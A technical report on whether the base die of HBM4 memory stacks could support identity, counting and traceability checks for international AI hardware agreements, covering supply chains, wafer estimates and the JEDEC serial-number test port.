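# Identity and verification features in the HBM4 base die

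## What a memory stack is and what a verifier would want to know about it

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is computer memory made by stacking memory chips and placing the stack right beside a processor. Most of the leading chips for training and running AI models depend on it. If governments agree to limit AI hardware, a verifier will have to check whether they keep the agreement, and it will need to know where the hardware is. Most plans rely on counting processors, but a verifier could count memory stacks too. With the fourth generation, HBM4, most makers moved the bottom chip of the stack to a manufacturing process meant for processors, which leaves room for new circuits. Some of those circuits could give each stack an identity that outsiders can check.

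### Inside the package

An AI accelerator contains several separate pieces of silicon, called dies, under a lid that makes it look like one large chip. The processor die, called the host, does the arithmetic. HBM stacks sit along two of its edges. The host and stacks rest on the interposer, a layer of silicon or other material that carries the wiring between them. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) puts the number of wires between the host and a single HBM3E stack at more than 1,000, which is too many to fit on an ordinary circuit board in so little space.

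A stack of that generation has eight or twelve core dies, which hold the data, on top of one base die, which connects them to the host. The core dies are DRAM, the same basic technology as a laptop's main memory. Vertical metal connections called through-silicon vias carry power and signals through the dies. The finished stack is less than a millimetre tall. Its speed comes more from the number of wires than from the speed of each one. Micron, one of the three main makers, gives the bandwidth of HBM4 as over 2.8 terabytes per second.

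Suppose the host is running a language model and needs a block of the model's weights. The memory controller, a circuit on the host, uses the block's address to find the stack, row and column that hold it, then sends a command to open the row. The command travels from the host's edge across the interposer to the base die, which passes it up the vias to the right core die. There, amplifiers read the tiny electric charges in the row and turn them into ones and zeros. A second command selects the columns to read, and the data travel back down the vias, through the base die and across the interposer to the host. For every new token (a word or part of a word), the host reads the weights this way, along with the stored record of the conversation so far.

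Nothing in this exchange identifies the stack. The controller selects it by the wires that connect them, so any working stack of the right type in the same position would return data equally well. Ordinary operation therefore gives a verifier no evidence about which stack is in the package. Makers test, repair and identify stacks through a separate, slow serial interface called the test port.

The base die interests a verifier because every command and every bit of data passes through it, and because it is the only die in the stack that touches the interposer.

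### Why a verifier would care about memory

*High Bandwidth Memory* (Freed, Pilz and colleagues, 2026), a primer from the research organisation RAND, says that most leading AI chips use HBM. Patel and colleagues say that all leading accelerators for generative AI do. The weaker claim is safer for a treaty because designs with other kinds of memory exist, though Patel and colleagues rate their performance as worse. Dependence on HBM also seems to be growing. Nvidia's A100 carried 80 gigabytes of it, and the planned Rubin Ultra is to carry 1,024. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), an analysis of US export controls, estimates that HBM now accounts for half the production cost of an AI chip.

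Freed and colleagues count only three companies that make HBM at a globally competitive scale, using a handful of facilities in East Asia. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%. These shares move quickly (a year earlier SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%), but a verifier with inspectors at all three firms could ignore these changes.

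A fourth maker would matter much more. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reports that ChangXin Memory Technologies, China's largest DRAM maker, plans to begin limited HBM3E production by the end of the year, with only 20% to 30% of its chips usable. In February 2026, AI Frontiers estimated that China would produce enough HBM that year for about 600,000 accelerators comparable to Nvidia's H100, but called the figure highly uncertain. An agreement that left out Chinese makers would therefore already have a gap, which would probably widen.

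The stack is also a product in its own right, which its maker finishes before a packaging firm joins it to the host. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망*, reports from Korean customs data that 22% of the country's HBM exports in September 2026 went to Malaysia. US law also treats the stack as a separate item. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, from the think tank CSIS, lists country-wide limits on HBM first among the changes of December 2024. People can also divert a stack without its intended processor, and TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* covers the latest reports that they do.

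Tracking memory helps a verifier most when its coverage of processors is incomplete. If it already tracked every processor, tracking memory would probably add little beyond a cross-check. AI Frontiers reports that Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million Samsung stacks before the 2024 controls took effect, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators, and that Huawei still relied mainly on such stockpiles in early 2026. A verifier with inspectors in Korea and Taiwan but none at the factories that make Huawei's processors could miss the processors entirely and still notice millions of stacks leaving Samsung. This advantage lasts only as long as makers of untracked processors have to buy memory from firms the verifier can watch.

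### Four questions about a stack

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count as a verification mechanism anything that makes one party more confident that another is keeping to the rules, which usually means a way to detect violations. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, add a useful pair of roles: a Prover tries to show that it complies, and a Verifier weighs all the available information. Applied to memory, the Verifier's task comes down to four questions:

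- Who made this stack?
- How many stacks exist?
- Where is this one now?
- Which host uses it?

A verifier would want to know who made a stack mostly because it may have come from an undeclared factory. The verifier's count should already include any stack from a declared factory. A stack from anywhere else is evidence of a production line outside the agreement, or of a false declaration by a known maker.

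Counting the stacks in existence is hard because production losses are large and only the maker knows them well. Reuters' sources put yield, the share of output that meets specifications, at around 70% for SK Hynix. Suppose a factory with that yield declares 50%. For every 100 stacks it starts, it reports 50 good ones but has 70, so it can sell 40% more than it declares without buying extra material. Watching only what enters the factory wouldn't reveal this, so a verifier has to count finished stacks after the last test and see the rejects destroyed.

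Trade data don't fill the gap either. Kwon describes how analysts at the investment firm Bernstein estimated each Korean maker's HBM revenue from regional export statistics. In September, the export value per unit of weight was about four times as high for Samsung as for SK Hynix. The analysts took this as a sign of a stronger product, not of a fourfold difference in price. Figures this coarse might reveal a large shift in trade, but they can't show that a particular ten thousand stacks are missing. The number of working stacks also falls over time as hardware breaks. Patel and colleagues name HBM failures as the leading cause of GPU failures in data centres, so a cheating party could plausibly blame missing stacks on breakage.

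A memory stack can provide very little evidence of its current location. Scher and Thiergart discuss AI chips that prove their rough location by responding to servers around the world, with the response time limiting how far away the chip can be. A bare stack has no network connection and, in a warehouse, no power, so a verifier has to rely on records and inspections to locate it until somebody installs it. After that, the stack is wherever its host is, and the verifier needs to know which host uses it.

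Circuits in the base die could help most with that last question. A powered stack has a working link to a particular processor, so the two could in principle produce evidence that they are paired. Shipping papers can show only that both parts once arrived at the same packaging plant.

### Identifier, authentication, attestation, traceability

People often run these four words together, and the differences decide what a verifier can conclude.

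An identifier is a number that names one device. Like a car's number plate, it is quick to read and useful for looking up a record, but a plate can easily be moved to another car. Reading the number from a stack shows only that the stack carries it, not that the maker first gave it to that stack.

Authentication is proof that a device is the one it is claimed to be. A person can be identified by a fingerprint, which is hard to copy and part of the body. The closest equivalent in a chip is a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose output differs from chip to chip because of random manufacturing variation. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), a paper on tamper-resistant processors, makes the same comparison and notes that the manufacturer can neither predict nor control the variation. A fingerprint identifies someone only if there is an earlier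 print to compare it with. Similarly, somebody has to record a device's data while it is still in trusted hands, a step called enrolment. A stack that was never enrolled can't be authenticated later by any method.

Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity and state, made in answer to a fresh challenge. The verifier sends a random number that it has never used before. The device combines that number with its identity and a report of its condition, and signs the whole message with a secret key. The verifier then checks the signature against the public key recorded at enrolment. Because the number is new, nobody can pass off a recording of an old answer as a current one. Anyone who extracts the secret key can still sign anything, which Scher and Thiergart call the main security issue for proofs of location. A valid signature also shows only that the key signed the report,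 so a badly designed device can sign a false one.

A physical unclonable function (PUF) can support both authentication and attestation, since a chip can also derive its signing key from the PUF's output. Authentication identifies the stack, and attestation can add facts such as which host the stack is currently working with.

A stack is traceable if a verifier can find out and check who made it, what device it is in now, and which people and firms have held it in turn. This takes records as well as features in the silicon. A license plate makes a car traceable only in combination with a vehicle register and a legal duty to report each sale. Stacks would need a registry recording where each one was made, sold, installed, scrapped or lost. If nobody recorded the last two sales, a stack would be untraceable even if it could be authenticated perfectly. Among parties that mostly trust each other,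 a well-kept registry with plain serial numbers might be good enough.

### What others have written

Work on verifying AI agreements has so far treated HBM mainly as something to monitor at the factory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, recommends HBM production as one of the places to start monitoring and suggests that inspectors could recognise AI chips by their large HBM capacity. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring* (If Anyone Builds It), the online version of the same commentary, does not propose giving each stack its own identity.

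*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, sorting the measures in eight proposals for international agreements into categories. Six of the proposals include tracking chip production, and seven include a registry of chip locations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), for instance, includes both. None of the categories concerns the identity of memory stacks, though Koopmanschap and Barten cite the small number of HBM makers as one reason monitoring production is feasible. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also deals with chips and suggests that its methods could serve later agreements.

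The literature on export controls covers HBM much more closely, but it proposes remedies in law and enforcement. AI Frontiers recommends three measures to curb smuggling, which are warning packaging firms about suspicious orders, rewarding whistleblowers and increasing the budget of the US agency in charge.

Security engineers have designed some of the necessary circuits for other purposes. *YAVIN* (2026) places a root of trust (the small circuit that holds a device's secret key and starts every security check) inside the memory device and derives its secrets from how DRAM cells behave at power-up. Researchers have also studied roots of trust for packages that combine several dies, and *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) cites some of this research.

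A brief literature search in late 2026 found no published design that puts treaty verification into an HBM base die, though a longer search might. Existing security work would need substantive changes to serve this purpose. *YAVIN* protects data from an untrusted memory controller and an untrusted connection between processor and memory, which helps an owner who wants the protection to work. Under a treaty, the owner may be the one trying to defeat it, with the stack in a private laboratory and a government's budget.

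## The move of the base die to logic processes

Through HBM3E, memory makers designed their own base dies and produced them on their own DRAM lines. With HBM4, SK Hynix and Samsung moved the base die to foundry logic processes, and Micron plans to follow one generation later. They wanted more speed and lower power, and none of their stated reasons concerns identity. The move might still help a verifier, because it makes room for new circuits and because, for many stacks, the memory maker now needs a base die from a second factory, sometimes at another company, before it can finish the product.

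### Why a memory process was no longer enough

The HBM4 standard, which the industry body JEDEC published in April 2025, doubles the data connections between stack and host from 1,024 to 2,048. Each connection may carry up to 8 gigabits per second, for a total of about 2 terabytes per second (Sean, 2026, *HBM Base Die, Explained*). Products already run faster than that. Samsung (2026) lists a normal speed of 11.7 gigabits per second for each connection in its HBM4 and a maximum of 13, at which the whole stack carries 3.3 terabytes per second.

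The base die drives the stack's end of all these connections. It sends bits by charging or discharging wires across the interposer, billions of times a second on each wire. DRAM processes aren't good at this. Their flat transistors lag behind the fin-shaped transistors of foundry processes in speed, signal quality and power efficiency, according to TrendForce's *Memory Giants Diverge on HBM Base Die* (2025), which draws on Korean press reports. Logic processes also offer more layers of metal wiring (Ahmad, Wong and Nishball, *ISSCC 2026*, 2026), which a base die needs because it is crowded with connections. ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a write-up of a talk at an annual chip conference, lists more than 20,000 vertical vias and 16,148 solder bumps for SK Hynix's HBM4.

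Tom's Hardware's *HBM undergoes major architectural shakeup* calls proper routing on a DRAM process close to impossible. This overstates the difficulty, because Micron ships HBM4 with a base die made in its own fabs.

A logic process also saves energy by letting the base die run at a lower voltage. The energy needed to switch a wire is proportional to the square of the voltage. HBM3E base dies run at 1.1 volts, and the ones TSMC makes for HBM4 on its 12nm-class process run at 0.8. (Such names label generations of a process, and a smaller number means a newer and denser one.) Each switch should therefore take (0.8/1.1)² = 0.53 times as much energy, which would make the die about 1.9 times as efficient. TrendForce (2025) reports an expected improvement of about 1.5 times, presumably because some of the die's power doesn't depend on voltage in this way. For a custom die on TSMC's 3nm-class process,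 at 0.75 volts, the formula gives 2.2 times and TSMC says 2. Total power still rises because the stack moves more data. According to figures from the chip design firm GUC, reprinted by Tom's Hardware, the interface circuits use 6 watts for HBM3E and 9 watts for HBM4E, which has 2.5 times the bandwidth.

Samsung has also used the new process to improve the self-test engine, a circuit in every stack that writes patterns into the memory and checks that they come back intact. In HBM3E, according to Ahmad and colleagues, the DRAM process left so little power and area for this engine that it could run only a small set of fixed patterns. The engine in Samsung's HBM4 is programmable and can issue every row and column command in the standard, at full speed and in any order. It is the best precedent for an identity circuit, because Samsung found it worthwhile to put such a programmable circuit in the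 base die even though it neither stores nor carries customers' data. But the engine improves Samsung's yields, and an identity circuit would bring Samsung no comparable benefit unless a customer or a government asked for one.

### Who makes the base dies

The three large makers chose different approaches to the base die for HBM4 and are converging, at least partly, for HBM4E. In this table, "confirmed" means the company itself has said so, and "reported" means only the press has.

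| Maker | HBM4 base die | HBM4E base die |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | TSMC logic process (confirmed), 12nm class (reported) | TSMC 3nm class under consideration (reported); Intel for some of the supply (reported, and the company disputes parts of the story) |
| Samsung | Own 4nm process (confirmed) | Own 4nm process (reported); TSMC 3nm class for Nvidia's custom design (reported) |
| Micron | Made in-house (confirmed), on a DRAM process (reported) | TSMC, for standard and custom dies (confirmed) |

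On its September 2025 earnings call, Micron (2025) described its HBM4 base die as in-house and based on CMOS. CMOS is the ordinary way of building transistor circuits, and both memory and logic processes use it, so the description fits either. TrendForce reports that Micron uses a DRAM process, which is probably right, since Micron's business is memory.

Using a memory process for the HBM4 base die seems to have hurt Micron less than some observers expected. Zakaria (2025), in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, judged Micron's HBM4 worse than its rivals' because of this base die, with each connection running at about 9 gigabits per second compared with their 10 or more. In March 2026, as Sean recounts, Micron announced volume shipments for Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform at over 11 gigabits per second. A base die from a memory fab was apparently still good enough for a leading accelerator in 2026.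 Micron is nevertheless switching to TSMC, which it named on the same 2025 call as the manufacturer of both its standard and its custom HBM4E base dies. TrendForce's *Micron More Upbeat on Outlook, Reportedly Sets 2027 HBM4E Ramp with TSMC* (2026) quotes an executive who expects production to ramp up in 2027.

Hsiao (2026), in *Samsung reportedly taps TSMC for custom HBM base dies*, separates Micron's confirmed deal with TSMC from two stories that rest on press reports. The first is that SK Hynix may give Intel part of its base-die production, starting with HBM4E. TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Weighs Intel for HBM4E Base Dies* (2026) traces this to the Korean paper Herald Business and adds that SK Hynix replied that "some of the reports are not true", without saying which. The second is that Samsung has reportedly agreed to Nvidia's request to use TSMC's 3nm process for one custom product,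 according to Shaik (2026) in *Samsung may use rival TSMC for Nvidia's custom HBM4E base dies*. Samsung would then buy base dies from its main foundry rival while making the standard ones itself. It has no plan to give up its own production, and Wang (2026), in *Samsung to use 2nm process for HBM5 base die*, reports that the generation after HBM4E will use Samsung's 2nm process.

Cost explains much of this shopping around. Herald Business estimates that a TSMC base die for HBM4 could cost three to four times as much as one of SK Hynix's core dies. Another Korean outlet, Business Post, puts TSMC's logic dies at up to 20% of SK Hynix's HBM4 production costs. The two figures are roughly consistent, since a base die that costs as much as three core dies makes up 3/15, or 20%, of the silicon cost of a stack with twelve core dies. At that price, a maker will want a good reason for anything that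 increases the die's area or lowers its yield, though a small circuit in an unused corner would not noticeably affect either.

Base dies can't be counted from published accounts. Sean notes that in both July and October 2026, Samsung credited base dies with better foundry results but did not give their revenue or their share of its wafers.

### Custom base dies

All standard HBM4 base dies have the same interface. HBM4E adds an option in which the core dies stay standard but the base die is designed for one customer. Tom's Hardware describes several degrees of customisation. The simplest keeps the standard interface and adds some logic or a cache behind it. A more ambitious version moves the memory controller from the host into the base die and replaces the wide standard interface with the customer's own narrower, faster link. Researchers at KAIST in Korea also want to add small processors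 so that some of the computing happens inside the stack.

Nvidia's NVHBM, announced on 26 August 2026, is of the more ambitious kind, with a controller inside the stack instead of on the host. The host sends its request over Nvidia's link, and the controller works out which rows to open and when. According to Nvidia's technical post, this gives up to 30% more bandwidth and 15% lower memory power than standard HBM4E, and reduces the area of the interface and its supporting circuits by up to 67%. In its announcement, Nvidia named Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip designer, as the first partner and said that future Nvidia GPUs will use the same technology.

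Counterpoint Research is sceptical of most of these numbers in *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026). Outsiders can check only the 67%, which follows from the number of pins. The other comparisons are with HBM4E, which isn't shipping yet. Counterpoint also notes that the chip designer Marvell specified much the same architecture in December 2024. Nvidia has a named customer and a whole rack system to sell with the architecture, both of which Marvell lacked.

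For a verifier, the important change is who can use the stack. A diverted standard HBM4 stack has many possible buyers because it should work with any host built for the standard interface, whereas an NVHBM stack should work only with a host that has Nvidia's link. This narrows down where an NVHBM stack could be in use, though it doesn't identify the stack. The memory makers are also to build the base die from a single Nvidia design, so if Nvidia added a circuit to that design, it would appear in stacks from several makers.

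Nvidia's technical post lists benefits in bandwidth, area and power, but no identity or security feature. This suggests that identity wasn't among the reasons for the design. The design could still include such a feature, since companies don't publish every circuit and Nvidia may see little marketing value in this one.

ServeTheHome's *Samsung Evolving HBM Base Die at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) details a three-phase plan for the base die that Samsung presented at the same conference where SK Hynix spoke. In the first phase, which resembles NVHBM, a compact link replaces the wide interface and the memory controller moves into the base die. Even with the controller there, Samsung expects a lot of silicon to be left over. The core dies largely determine the footprint of the stack, so the base die has to be about as large as they are however little it does, and most of a standard base die is passive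 routing.

In the second phase, Samsung wants to fill some of this space with sensors for temperature, voltage, ageing and process variation (differences in how each die's transistors turned out), more self-test circuits, connections for external memory and small processors. ServeTheHome's account mentions no identity or security feature, but several of the planned circuits would be useful to one. The sensors, for example, need a way to get their readings out of the stack, and an identity circuit would need the same.

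Heat can limit what is added to the base die even where there is spare area. Samsung expects power density in the interface region to rise from 0.5 to over 2 watts per square millimetre between HBM4E and HBM5, and it names heat as a main obstacle to putting processors into the base die. Heat should hardly be a problem for an identity circuit that runs for a fraction of a second when queried. It would matter more for a circuit that encrypted or signed all traffic between stack and host, because that circuit would run whenever the memory was in use.

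The third phase, which Samsung calls zHBM, would put the core dies directly on top of the processor, without an interposer or today's interface between stack and host. There might then be no separate base die, and any identity feature would have to be in the processor or the core dies. Nothing in Samsung's plan suggests that this will happen soon, but a treaty meant to last for decades shouldn't depend on memory always having a base die.

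### Would counting base dies cap the number of stacks?

The move to logic processes could simplify verification. Every stack needs one base die, and few fabs make base dies, so a verifier can count the base dies those fabs produce. The verifier can then put an upper limit on the number of stacks without relying on the memory makers' reports.

In any period, a maker can't finish more stacks than the base dies it receives plus those it already has in storage. But this is only an upper limit, because some base dies go into stacks that fail. The factory in the earlier example, which understates its yield, would raise no alarm, because its 70 finished stacks are fewer than the 100 base dies it received. A maker that cheats this way buys its base dies openly and lies about what became of them, so counting base dies doesn't replace inspecting rejects.

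In every generation of HBM on sale, each stack needs one base die, and this will remain true until something like zHBM arrives. That requirement matters less if AI chips can do without HBM. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, and that half of them will be the 950PR model, which uses slower memory closer to that in laptops and phones. The 950PR suits the AI work that depends least on memory speed. A cap on HBM stacks would limit the best Chinese accelerators but not the 950PR.

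The argument is weakest in its claim that few fabs make base dies. Micron's HBM4 is the clearest exception. Micron makes the base dies in its own fabs, so monitoring TSMC and Samsung Foundry would miss all of them. The exception should shrink from 2027, when TSMC makes the base dies for Micron's HBM4E. But Micron's HBM4 has shown that a DRAM process can produce a competitive HBM4 base die, so a maker that wanted to avoid the logic fabs could go back to a DRAM process.

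Older generations are a larger exception. HBM3E base dies also came from DRAM lines, and by September 2025 Micron had agreed prices for the vast majority of the HBM3E it would sell in 2026. A cap that begins with HBM4 would not cover those stacks, or the Chinese stockpiles of Samsung stacks, which Epoch AI describes as largely HBM2E. Accelerators with HBM3E are still fast. Nvidia's B300 uses it to reach 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth.

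Chinese makers may in time weaken the argument most, because HBM from ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) and XMC doesn't need a base die from TSMC or Samsung. Reports disagree about how close CXMT is to volume production. Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* cites a Korean report that CXMT's HBM3 was still in testing and unlikely to reach mass production in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with Reuters' account of limited HBM3E production by the end of the year. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the two firms will supply enough HBM in 2026 for about 240,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT accelerators.

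Zakaria thinks CXMT could make the HBM4 base die in two ways. It could copy Micron and use an advanced DRAM process, which would reduce bandwidth by an estimated 10%, though CXMT would first have to develop such a process. Or it could use a 12nm-class logic process, which Zakaria thinks would work but with higher power use and coarser connections. Neither would match the best products, but a government that wants an undeclared supply of memory may accept that.

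The second of these routes is open to others as well, so adequate base dies could come from quite a few more places than the very few that make the best ones. Despite the race to 4nm and 3nm, SK Hynix, the market leader, reportedly makes its HBM4 with 12nm-class base dies. Chip companies have had processes of this class for about a decade. According to Epoch AI, China's largest foundry, SMIC, already mass-produces chips on a 7nm-class process, so the logic process shouldn't be what stops China from making a 12nm-class base die.

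*A verifier can count what those fabs produce.* This seems physically feasible because the known fabs are large, fixed and few. Whether the count can be trusted depends on who keeps the records. TSMC makes SK Hynix's base dies in one country, and SK Hynix builds the stacks in another. TSMC's shipments should match SK Hynix's receipts, so the two companies would have to coordinate their lies to falsify the count. Samsung makes both the base die and the core dies and assembles the stack, so it keeps both sets of records. An inspector can still count there, but has no outside figure to check the count against. If the reports about Nvidia's design are correct, there will eventually be an outside figure for some of Samsung's stacks too.

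The cross-check between companies is probably more useful than the cap. If SK Hynix and Micron both buy all their base dies from outside foundries once HBM4E and its successors have replaced older products, about two thirds of the market (at current shares) could be checked against a second company's records. This wasn't possible with HBM3E. The cross-check works only for makers inside the agreement and doesn't help find makers outside it.

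### How many wafers a million stacks need

A rough estimate shows how hard the counting would be. Foundries make chips on round wafers of silicon 300 millimetres across, then cut them into dies. SK Hynix's slides, as ServeTheHome reports them, give the size of an HBM4 stack as 12.8 by 11 millimetres in one place and 12.4 by 11 in another. The larger figure gives an area of 140.8 square millimetres, and the base die takes up about the whole footprint. A standard approximation for the number of whole dies N of area A on a wafer of diameter d is:

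N = πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, which gives 502. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge, about 56. That leaves 446, or slightly fewer after allowing for the gaps where the saw cuts.

Base-die yields are a trade secret, so this estimate assumes that 80% of the dies work. Each wafer then provides 357 good base dies, and a million good dies require about 2,800 wafers. But some good base dies end up in bad stacks. If 70% of stacks pass their final test, in line with the yield Reuters' sources gave for SK Hynix, a million finished stacks require 1.43 million good base dies, or about 4,000 wafers.

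| Base dies that work | Stacks that pass | Wafers per million stacks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 2,800 |
| 80% | 70% | 4,000 |
| 60% | 70% | 5,300 |

The estimate of 4,000 wafers isn't very sensitive to the guesses behind it, and it is tiny by the standards of a large foundry. TSMC's total capacity in 2024 was equivalent to roughly 17 million wafers of this size, so 4,000 would be about 0.02% of a year's capacity. The share of capacity for the particular process would be more informative, but TSMC doesn't publish capacity by process. On a production line that starts 20,000 wafers a month, a round number chosen for illustration, 4,000 wafers would be six days of wafer starts.

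A million stacks would equip only 125,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will sell 5.9 million AI chips in 2026. If each carried eight HBM4 stacks (many carry HBM3E instead), they would need 47 million stacks and about 190,000 wafers of base dies, which is only 1.1% of TSMC's capacity.

These small shares make the cap harder to enforce. Base dies are unlikely to limit the supply of stacks for long, since a foundry could double its base-die output by shifting a small part of its capacity. An outsider also couldn't estimate base-die production from a fab's size, electricity use or total wafer count, because the uncertainty would be far larger than the production itself. The verifier would need the foundry's own records of which design went onto which wafer, and a way to audit them. A secret production line could also be small. By the same arithmetic, 1,000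 wafers of base dies a month would be enough for 3 million stacks a year.

Core-die capacity is a better basis for estimating production than base-die capacity. A stack with twelve core dies has only one base die, and the core dies are nearly as large. At similar yields, a million stacks would take close to 50,000 DRAM wafers, which are much harder to hide than 4,000 logic wafers. A verifier with limited access would probably learn more from the memory fabs than from the foundries.

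Diversion is even harder to detect from wafer totals. Ten thousand missing stacks, enough for 1,250 accelerators, correspond to about 40 wafers of base dies, which would fit in two standard 25-wafer carriers. A foundry could lose that many wafers to an ordinary production fault. To distinguish a fault from a diversion, a verifier would have to account for individual dies, and each die would need its own number.

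## Serial numbers and what they prove

Standard HBM stacks already have serial numbers. JEDEC's *High Bandwidth Memory (HBM) DRAM* (2015), the HBM2 standard, requires each stack to hold an 82-bit record called DEVICE_ID. The record includes the maker, the week of manufacture and a number unique to the device, so a verifier doesn't need a new circuit in the base die just to tell stacks apart. But anyone who can read the record can also repeat it, so what it proves depends on who reads it and whether they would gain by lying.

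### What the record contains

| Field | Bits | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | 4 | Codes for Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron; 13 others reserved |
| Place of manufacture | 4 | Maker's own code |
| Year | 8 | Counted from 2011 |
| Week | 8 | Week of the year |
| Serial number | 34 | "Unique ID per device" |
| Part number | 7 | Maker's own code |
| Technical properties | 17 | Density, stack height, working channels, supported features |

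For example, a Samsung stack made in week 30 of 2020 would have the maker code 0001, the year code 00001001 (nine years after 2011) and the week code 00011110.

A 34-bit field allows about 17.2 billion serial numbers. The 47 million stacks estimated earlier for Nvidia's 2026 output would use less than 0.3% of them. JEDEC doesn't specify whether Samsung and Micron may both use the same serial number, so a registry should identify each stack by the combination of its maker, place and date of manufacture, and serial number.

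The record belongs to the whole stack. The base die is optional under the 2015 standard, so each maker can choose which die holds the number. JEDEC also requires an identity record for each channel (one of up to eight independent sections of an HBM2 stack's memory), for makers that want to identify a device in finer detail. Each core die typically holds two channels, so a maker could use these records to number the core dies separately. That would help a verifier, because core dies are a better basis than base dies for estimating production.

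### Reading it

The test port follows a general standard for testing circuits inside chips, IEEE 1500. It has one wire for data going in, one for data coming out of each channel, a clock and a few control wires. A read takes four steps:

1. The host brings the port out of reset. It can do this about half a millisecond after the stack's own reset ends, before the memory is ready for use.
2. The host sends a 12-bit instruction, one bit per clock tick. Four bits select a channel, or all of them, and the other eight are the code for DEVICE_ID.
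3. The host gives a capture signal, and the stack copies the 82 bits into a shift register, a row of cells that moves its contents along by one place at each tick.
4. The host holds the shift signal for 82 ticks and collects one bit at each, lowest first. The serial number arrives on ticks 19 to 52.

Reading a serial number takes roughly 100 clock ticks, or 2 microseconds at the port's top speed of 50 megahertz. A data centre with 100,000 accelerators and eight stacks in each could read every number in under two seconds of port time, even one after another. JEDEC allows this read at any time during normal operation, so the data centre wouldn't have to interrupt its work.

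DEVICE_ID is read-only, and no instruction in the standard can change it. However, the standard leaves 128 instruction codes for makers' own use, and some of these could write to the memory that holds the number.

### HBM4 and custom base dies

HBM3 seems to have kept the serial number. In *Testing and Training HBM (High Bandwidth Memory) DRAM Using IEEE 1500*, a 2024 post for the design-software company Cadence, Vatsal Patel says every HBM generation through HBM3 has the test port and lists a unique device ID among the data the port returns. Synopsys, another design-software company, describes reading HBM3's error records through the same port.

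HBM4 very probably has a serial number too, though the evidence is less direct. Synopsys lists IEEE 1500 support as a feature of the HBM4 interface circuit it sells to host designers. JEDEC announced in April 2025 that HBM4 would work with existing HBM3 controllers, which makes a radical change to the port unlikely. The layout of the record must be at least a little different, because HBM4 has 32 channels and the 2015 record has room to list only eight. A registry would therefore have to accept several formats.

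Custom base dies are less certain to have a DEVICE_ID. JEDEC marks it as required, but only companies that want to claim conformance with the standard have to include it. A custom die that keeps the standard interface would probably keep the record too, since its maker could then reuse existing test programs. Nvidia's NVHBM replaces the interface, so the standard doesn't require its base die to have a DEVICE_ID.

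Makers will still want to test and repair stacks with custom base dies. Semiconductor Engineering's *Are You Ready For HBM4?* describes base dies that contain a memory controller, a test engine and direct test access for the memory maker. Makers will probably keep some kind of identifying number in custom dies out of habit, but an agreement that relied on it should still name custom dies explicitly.

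### The host controls the test port

A stack can't start a read by itself. ASSET InterTech's *How 3D stacks are being tested today* explains that HBM lacks the small controller that runs the test interface on most chips, so the host has to generate every control signal. In an early design that used a programmable chip as the host, the host's own test mode froze the signals that the memory needed, and the designers had to add a second controller.

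JEDEC also permits a host to run without the port if the designer ties the port's reset wire to a low voltage. Few designers would want to do this, because a host also uses the port to replace broken connections with spare ones. Intel's *Memory Interface Signals*, part of the documentation for a chip with HBM2, includes the port's wires among the connections between host and memory. An agreement that used the port would still have to forbid running without it.

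Where the test port is connected, the host's designer decides who may use it. Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*, tested 36 HBM2 stacks on 18 AMD boards in their own laboratory. They could send the memory any sequence of ordinary commands, but they couldn't establish for certain who had made it. The host gave users no access to the test port, and the board's manufacturer kept the supplier's name secret under a non-disclosure agreement. A white paper suggested that the supplier was Samsung.

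An inspector with the same boards and no special rights would also have been unable to read the maker's code. Reading it was technically easy and would have taken a few microseconds in any stack, but a design decision and a contract prevented it. An agreement could override both.

### Could an inspector go around the host?

HBM has a second test interface that doesn't depend on the host. JEDEC reserves 60 connections for this direct-access port, which is meant for the memory maker, and requires them to run directly to pins on the outside of the package. Broadcom's *StrataDNX HBM Configuration and Debugging Guide* (2021) shows this in a network chip with two HBM2 stacks, where the connections cross the interposer to the solder balls under the package and are used for factory tests. Synopsys notes that the port lets the memory maker diagnose the memory even after package assembly. The port's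 circuits are in the base die. *DL-PIM* (2025), a paper on computing inside memory, describes an area of the die set aside for them and for test logic.

An inspector could probably read the serial number this way, but only with the memory maker's instructions or test equipment. JEDEC lets each maker define what the pins do, so the standard doesn't guarantee that DEVICE_ID is available through them.

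The inspector would also have to control how the package starts up. One of the 60 pins turns direct access on and the ordinary test port off. The host can disable that pin by setting a bit in the stack, which stays set until the stack loses power. An owner could program every host to do this at start-up, possibly for innocent security reasons. The inspector would therefore have to cut the power, restore it and finish the read before the host runs any of the owner's software.

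Reaching the pins is probably harder than any of this. They are on the underside of a package that a server maker has soldered to a board, and the board's designer has little reason to connect factory test pins to anything. Eight stacks with 60 pins each would also need 480 pins in total. JEDEC offers a version that reduces this to 196 by giving each stack 20 pins of its own and letting up to four stacks share another 18.

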